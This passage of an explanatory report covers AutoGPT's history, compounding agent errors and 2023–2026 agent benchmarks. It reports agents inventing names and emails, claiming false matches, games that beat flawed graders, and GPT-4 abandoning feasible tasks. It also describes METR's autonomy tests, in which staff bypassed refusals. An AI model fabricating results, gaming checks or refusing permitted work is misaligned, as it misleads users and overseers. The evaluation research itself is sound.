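Yang and colleagues also had the imitation learner suggest an action at each step, which AutoGPT could accept or reject. On WebShop, GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% without suggestions to 30% with one suggestion and 32% with five to choose from, and the last increase amounted to four more purchases than without suggestions. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 12% to 20% with one suggestion but fell to 6% when the suggestion was random. In ALFWorld, where the imitation learner's suggestions were often repetitive, GPT-4 completed four more games, while GPT-3.5 fell from ten successes to four.

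GPT-4 was evidently better at ignoring bad advice, but it still accepted some. One customer wanted a faux-leather storage box measuring 60 × 40 × 40 cm. The imitation learner suggested a product whose title gave a size beginning "40x40". GPT-4 accepted the suggestion, wrote that the size, material and price all matched, and put "N/A" under criticism.

### How errors compound

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are difficult. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

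success = pⁿ

For an agent that gets 95% of its steps right, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Xiao's figure for a small AutoGPT task is 50 steps. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step would almost always fail a task of that length. A modest improvement in reliability makes a large difference, which may partly explain why agents seemed to become useful so suddenly.

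The writer Chip Huyen used a similar calculation in a talk published by AI Engineer (2025). The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, errors are independent, and any error ends the task. The last assumption is often false. An agent that opens the wrong product page in WebShop can go back, and one that writes a faulty program can correct it after seeing the error message.

If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the formula becomes

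success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p still at 95% and r at 80%, only one step in 100 contains a mistake that the agent doesn't recover from, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. This calculation ignores the extra steps that recovery requires, but it shows that learning to recover can help as much as making one-fifth as many mistakes.

The value of r depends on the task as well as the model. To correct a mistake, the agent needs some sign that it has made one, and the mistake has to be reversible, like a bad search rather than a sent email.

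Errors are often not independent either. One error can make the next more likely, which lowers p in the formula. Lee gives an example from research by Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, who trained a neural network to play a kart-racing game by imitating his driving. Ross was a good driver and stayed near the middle of the track, so the network saw few examples of how to steer back from the edge. Once it drifted a little, the situation was unfamiliar and it was more likely to make further mistakes, until it drove off the track.

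Lee thinks something similar happened to AutoGPT and BabyAGI. A language model learns mostly by imitating text that people wrote, and little of that text shows an agent recovering from its own mistakes. In a loop, the model's mistakes also become part of its next prompt. After AutoGPT wrote that it had uploaded some files, later steps could treat the upload as fact.

### Why similar loops work now

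Ross and his adviser, Drew Bagnell, found a remedy for the racing game. They let the network drive while Ross supplied the correct steering for whatever situation it got into, then trained it on those corrections. After a few laps, it stayed on the track. This method, called DAgger, would need far too many human corrections to train a general language model. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the feedback can be automatic, so a model can make millions of mistakes and learn from them.

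Companies greatly increased this kind of training in 2024, and agents that could reliably complete long tasks appeared in the second half of that year. Lee also cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained by imitation got worse on unfamiliar problems as training continued, while models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well on them as on familiar ones.

One company's experience suggests that the model had been the limitation. In early 2024, StackBlitz tried to build a product that would create a whole app from a single request, but gave up because the models' code was not accurate enough. It tried again with models released in the middle of that year, and the idea worked. The product became Bolt.new. This account comes from the company's chief executive, Eric Simons, and is not a controlled comparison, but the plan for the product stayed much the same while the model changed.

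Lee's explanation fits these facts better than the view that AutoGPT's loop was a bad idea. It also fits two possibilities Borretti had raised, that the models were not yet good enough and that agents needed models trained for the purpose. But nobody has tested it directly, for example by running the original AutoGPT with a series of newer models. In the same period, context windows also grew, prices fell, and function calling made commands more dependable.

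Practice at recovering from mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested an ALFWorld imitation learner that had gotten this practice through DAgger training, but in one game it went to the same cabinet 13 times in a row. Current models also reason before they act, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake before acting on it.

### AutoGPT in 2026

AutoGPT's developers now call the original program AutoGPT Classic. In AutoGPT's *Introduction*, they describe the idea as having a language model repeatedly choose the next action, with the results of earlier actions added to its prompt, a description that would also fit most agents in use today. The developers no longer fix AutoGPT Classic's security problems, and in its README they call it an experiment that has finished its initial research phase.

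AutoGPT is now the name of a commercial platform, which customers can use online or run on their own computers. Paid subscriptions opened to everyone in the spring of 2026, according to AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026). The same update added a library where the agent saves procedures it has worked out. In 2023, Xiao had complained that a user who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one, because AutoGPT could not save its method for reuse. A month after that complaint, Voyager solved the same problem in Minecraft with its skill library.

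On its website, AutoGPT offers "a team of AI experts" for research, content, sales and operations. Pinecone is one of more than a hundred optional connections. Each expert has a much narrower job than the agent of March 2023, which was supposed to run a whole business. The sales expert, for example, compiles lists of sales prospects and drafts messages, and the company tells customers to review the work.

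## Independent benchmarks of 2023 agents

Most of the results so far come from people testing agents they had built. They chose the tasks, the prompts and the rival systems, and each choice could favour their agent, even unintentionally, as happened in Voyager's comparison with other agents.

In 2023, four teams with little or no stake in a particular agent published broader tests: AgentBench, WebArena, GAIA and a pilot study by METR. This removed one source of bias, but neutral teams can still write poor prompts or faulty graders, and later audits found many faults in tests like these.

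### AgentBench: 27 models in eight environments

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. One task in the operating-system environment is to make every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. The agent types a Linux command, sees what the system prints and types the next one.

| Environment | What the agent does | Score (%) | GPT-4 | Best open model |
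|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Types Linux commands | Tasks completed | 42.4 | 15.3 |
| Database | Queries and edits tables | Tasks completed | 32.0 | 14.7 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a huge store of linked facts | Overlap with the right answers | 58.8 | 23.5 |
| Card game | Commands a team of fish against a programmed opponent | Reward for winning | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a story by asking yes-or-no questions | Share of the plot found | 16.6 | 8.0 |
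| ALFWorld | Does household chores | Tasks completed | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| WebShop | Buys a requested product | Average reward | 61.1 | 52.1 |
| Web browsing | Chooses the next click or entry on a page | Correct steps | 29.0 | 20.0 |

AgentBench had every model write a thought and an action at each turn, much as in ReAct, with no retries or notes from earlier attempts. It therefore compares models using the same scaffold.

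A plain average of the eight scores would give too much weight to environments where every model scores well, such as WebShop. Liu and colleagues instead divided each score by the average of all the tested models in that environment:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (model's score in environment k ÷ average score in environment k)

GPT-4's 78.0% in ALFWorld counts as 6.0 because it is six times the average of 13.0%, while its 61.1 in WebShop counts as only 2.0. Its overall score was 4.01, compared with averages of 2.15 for the eight commercial models and 0.51 for the open ones. The best open model, CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters, scored 0.96, below every commercial model, although some developers had recently claimed that open models matched GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues tested no open model above 70 billion parameters. The scores are also relative to the models of 2023, and the main results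 include no human score.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak long-term reasoning, poor decisions and trouble following instructions. The types of failure varied a lot between environments. In the puzzles, about 83% of runs reached the turn limit or became repetitive. In ALFWorld, 64% of runs ended because the model issued a command that the game does not allow. In the database environment, 53% ended with a badly formatted reply, which the model had no chance to correct.

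A model can plan well and still fail in these last two ways. Claude 2 scored zero on web browsing, where the older Claude had scored 25%. The drop looks more like a formatting problem than a lost ability. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 completed 16% and 20% of the ALFWorld games, although GPT-3 had completed 78.4% with ReAct's prompts. Giving every model the same prompt is fair, but it can hide much of what some of them can do.

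### WebArena: working copies of websites

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the software site GitLab and a management system for online shops. They filled these with data from real sites and added a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. An agent can buy, post and delete things on these sites without affecting anyone, and the researchers can reset every site to the same starting state.

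One of the 812 tasks is to plan a route between Pittsburgh's art museums with as little driving as possible and add it to a project's introductory page on GitLab. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map and edit the right file. A simpler task is to find the customer who has cancelled the most orders.

For questions, the grader checks whether the reply matches the reference answer exactly or contains certain words, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same thing. For other tasks, a program inspects the site. If the task is to post a question in the New York forum about whether a visitor needs a car, the program finds the latest post and checks which forum it is in and what it contains. The agent can take any route to the result.

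The success rates, in per cent, for models that reasoned before each action were:

| | Told that some tasks are impossible | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.70 | 14.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.75 | 6.16 |
| PaLM 2 | 5.05 | not tested |
| People | 78.24 | not tested |

The usual figure for GPT-4 is 14.41%, from a later version of the paper. The first version reported 10.59%.

Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the agent should report this. When the prompt mentioned that tasks might be impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without this warning, it identified fewer impossible tasks but succeeded more often overall. The published percentages imply that 36 tasks were impossible, so an agent that called every task impossible would score 4.4%, almost as much as PaLM 2.

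Reasoning before each action raised GPT-3.5's score by only one or two points, compared with ReAct's ten-point gain in WebShop. GPT-4 was also inconsistent on tasks of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues made the 812 tasks from 241 templates, and of the 61 templates they examined, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. Versions of a template can differ in difficulty. Copying one named project on GitLab is simple, for instance, while copying all of Facebook's projects requires repeating the same steps many times.

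The human rate of 78% comes from five computer science students, who attempted 170 tasks and took just under two minutes per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving something out, such as giving a customer's name without the email address. A careful person could have avoided many of these errors, so an agent could score well above 78%. *WebATLAS* (2025) instead treats the figure as evidence that many of the tasks cannot be performed.

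### GAIA and its test of AutoGPT

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on the real web, whereas WebArena uses realistic copies of sites. Its 466 questions are tedious for people but not conceptually hard, and each has one short factual answer. Many require several tools, such as a browser, a program to read a spreadsheet and a way to interpret an image.

One easy question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote the question took eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. One of the hardest questions starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find his astronaut group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

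A program compares each answer with the official one and ignores small differences in format. This makes grading quick and lucky guesses unlikely, but it gives no credit for partial progress and does not check the method. *AutoAgent* (2025) also criticises the matching for rejecting some answers that mean the same as the official one.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of difficulty and the average time for an easy question.

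| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.65 |
| First page of a web search | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 6.8 |

These percentages work out at about 22 correct answers for AutoGPT and 20 for GPT-4 with no tools. AutoGPT's loop, web access and memory added almost nothing overall, and AutoGPT took longer than a person. Mialon and colleagues describe its results as disappointing even on Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but AutoGPT has the higher Level 1 score in their own table. It did badly on Level 2, where it answered only one of 245 questions correctly. Mialon and colleagues suspect that its prompts and settings were partly to blame.

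One of the paper's authors worked for AutoGPT, so the test was not entirely independent, though AutoGPT still scored poorly.

Plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services, more than tripled GPT-4's score. However, the researchers selected the plugins for each question by hand, a choice that tool use normally leaves to the model. Mialon and colleagues call the result an estimate of GPT-4's potential.

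The human average of 92% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers calculated it only from questions that had passed a check. Two people answered each new question, and if their answers disagreed for any reason other than a simple mistake, the researchers repaired or removed the question. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 92% and 15%.

### METR's pilot study

METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, wanted to know how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, acquiring computing power and running copies of themselves. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) chose 12 tasks that they considered easier than surviving in this way. They built three agents on GPT-4, one of which used a pre-release version, and a fourth on Claude. All four could run Linux commands, and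 three could also browse the web and delegate work to new copies of themselves.

Each agent tried each task once, and a person classified the result.

| Task | Agents that completed it | Agents that partly completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 | 0 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 | 0 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 | 0 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 | 2 |
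| Set up an open language model on a rented server | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other tasks, including fine-tuning a model | 0 | 0 |

In total, the agents completed nine of 48 runs, four of them by one of the GPT-4 agents. No agent completed any of the eight harder tasks. The researchers had developed their browsing tool partly on the BBC task, so that one success may slightly overstate what the agents could do.

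The agents often made sensible plans and completed many steps, then failed at the first serious obstacle. When asked to count the dogs in a picture, one agent decided to train an image-recognition model from scratch and invented a dataset for it, while another kept running the same broken program. In the Wikipedia task, the agents had to find the number of valid votes cast in Austria's 2022 presidential election. One agent did not scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait for the results, although the election was long over.

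Kinniment and colleagues saw the same patterns in other tasks. For one agent, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Agents invented names and email addresses when they could not find real ones. One wrongly concluded that its login details for the phone service were invalid. When agents delegated work to new copies of themselves, they often left out details the copies needed, such as a password, apparently because they did not account for the copies being unable to see their records.

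The models sometimes refused a task as unethical. Staff then edited the refusal and let the agent continue, because they wanted to measure what it could do. The results therefore provide no evidence about which tasks these agents would have carried out with their safety training intact.

Kinniment and colleagues stress that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because someone else could write a better scaffold for the same model or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning may explain why the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further, completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. But with only one run per task, a difference of a few tasks is weak evidence.

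### Shortcuts and faulty graders

Once a benchmark is public, developers can build an agent around its tasks. The usual protection is a hold-out, a set of test tasks that developers cannot see. GAIA keeps the answers to 300 of its questions secret, and AgentBench withholds its main test set. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks in 2024 and found that only five had a suitable hold-out or planned one. Seven had no hold-out and no sign of plans for one.

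WebArena had no hold-out set, so developers could tailor agents to its tasks. STeP, the top agent at the time, scored 35.8%, more than double GPT-4's original result, with the help of routines that its developers had written for those tasks. To open a forum user's profile, for example, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. Such a routine is reasonable for a known set of jobs, but it stops working if the forum changes its addresses, and it is no use on an unfamiliar site. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well STeP browses in general.

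Kapoor and colleagues also found that WebArena's forum limits how often a user can post, so an agent may fail simply because it attempts several posting tasks in a row. STeP's developers had removed eight tasks from the benchmark and marked some failures as successes, which makes their score hard to compare with other agents' scores.

Automatic graders sometimes accept wrong results and reject correct ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should accept a result only if the task is complete. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, seven had problems with the first condition and seven with the second.

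τ-bench tests customer-service agents. Some requests to its simulated airline are impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the booking unchanged. A program that always returned an empty reply passed 38% of the airline tasks, beating an agent built on GPT-4o. WebArena's 36 impossible tasks have a milder form of the same weakness.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that errors in text matching inflate WebArena scores by 5.2%. One of WebArena's rules accepts any reply that contains the right name, so an agent could pass by listing every customer. The grading can also be too strict. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) checked runs that the grader had failed and found that a fair number had succeeded. Some gave the right answer in an unexpected format, and others completed the task but ended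 with an action that the grader did not accept.

Researchers have since repaired much of WebArena. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the tasks and reference answers in the revised version, WebArena-Verified, have been checked, and its grader always gives the same verdict on the same run. But *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the necessary copy of Wikipedia was no longer available to download. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that for some tasks the new grader looks for a particular request from a web browser. An agent that does the same job by calling the site's programming interface never sends that request, so the researchers had to write a common grader for both kinds of agent.

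Agent benchmarks also usually leave out human help, so an agent that fails them may still be useful to someone willing to correct it. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from zero to over 86%.

### What the scores cost

Kapoor and colleagues had shown with HumanEval that simple retrying could match elaborate agents for much less money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applies this lesson by reporting cost next to accuracy. On GAIA it covers 14 models in two scaffolds, its own general-purpose agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. Some of the results on the 165 public questions were:

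| Model | Scaffold | Correct (%) | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | General-purpose agent | 64.8 | $666 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | General-purpose agent | 64.2 | $122 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Open Deep Research | 62.8 | $360 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | General-purpose agent | 58.2 | $73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Open Deep Research | 57.6 | $1,686 |
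| GPT-4.1 | Open Deep Research | 50.3 | $110 |
| GPT-4.1 | General-purpose agent | 49.7 | $74 |

The runs in the first two rows differ by a single question, but one cost more than five times as much as the other. Albayaydh and colleagues note that higher reasoning settings, which use more computation, lowered accuracy in most runs across the leaderboard's tests.

Cost also limits how carefully researchers can measure agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. Few teams repeat such tests often enough to give a margin of error. With 165 questions and a score near 60%, the standard error is nearly four percentage points, so the ranking of the top three rows could easily change on a second run.

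### Better models, better scaffolds and corrected tests

Albayaydh and colleagues report that the best WebArena score rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, and that a specialised business system achieved the higher score. Part of that rise came from changes in scaffolding rather than better models. *WebOperator* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 15.0% in one scaffold and 35.5% in another.

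Scaffolds made an even greater difference on GAIA. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) compares GPT-4-based systems on GAIA's hidden questions. GPT-4 alone scored 4%, AutoGPT 5% and two newer systems 24% and 26%. These two also solved a few Level 3 questions, which no system had done in the original test. The systems may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the gap suggests that AutoGPT's design was a large part of its problem, along with the model's limits.

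Comparisons that change only one thing at a time give a rough idea of what each kind of improvement contributes:

| What changed | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction in the prompt | GPT-4 on WebArena | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Scaffold | GPT-4 on WebArena | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| Scaffold | GPT-4 on GAIA | 4.0 | 25.9 |
| Model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | WebArena, same prompt | 6.2 | 14.4 |
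| Model, from GPT-4.1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GAIA, same scaffold | 49.7 | 64.2 |
| Human check of failed runs | GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite | 30.9 | 38.2 |

In the early part of this period, a good scaffold could improve scores more than a new model did. By 2025, the scaffold mattered much less in at least one case, since GPT-4.1 scored almost the same on GAIA with both of the leaderboard's scaffolds. Claude Opus 4 scored higher with one scaffold than with the other, but it also ran with a higher reasoning setting in that scaffold.

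The leaderboard's 64.8% on GAIA dates from October 2025, before the current models. The score is for questions whose answers are public, so a model may have been trained on those answers, or an agent may find them while searching. The figure is therefore not strictly comparable with scores on the hidden questions.

The last row of the table comes from October 2026. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, with written notes on its progress and a limit of 15 or 25 actions. Some runs also received a guide to the task's procedure. Across the four set-ups, the automatic grader accepted between 26% and 31% of the runs, and human review raised this to between 35% and 38%. The review covered only failed runs, so any that the grader had accepted by mistake still counted as successes.

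These scores are surprisingly low for such a recent model. The short limit does not seem to be the main reason, because allowing 25 actions instead of 15 gave about the same corrected results. An older system had reached 61.7% on the full benchmark, so the scaffold probably explains most of the difference. Some of GPT-5.5's failures would have been familiar in 2023, such as scrolling up and down the same page, stopping before it had looked everywhere and answering too soon.

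Other groups change the test itself. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a WebArena run in which the agent received short prompts for each category of site and five copies of GPT-4.1 could vote on whether its answer was correct. Results from such different set-ups should not be ranked together.

### Measuring tasks by length

METR has since moved from counting completed tasks to measuring the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Researchers time human experts on software and research tasks, give the same tasks to models, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This puts a two-minute lookup and a four-hour programming job on one scale and allows comparisons between models from different years.

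Albayaydh and colleagues summarise METR's results from March 2025. The best models then succeeded almost every time on tasks that take an expert less than about four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The length for a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In symbols, if a model could handle tasks of length h₀ at the start, then after m months the best models could handle

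h = h₀ × 2^(m/7)

The 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026 cover three doublings on that trend, so the length would now be eight times as great. This is an extrapolation, and the 10% figure for four-hour tasks describes models that are now well out of date.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most work, and the tasks an agent can complete 95% of the time are much shorter. METR's method works best where experts can agree on when a task is finished, so it would apply easily to the Wikipedia question in the 2023 pilot but hardly at all to AutoGPT's original goal of running a business.
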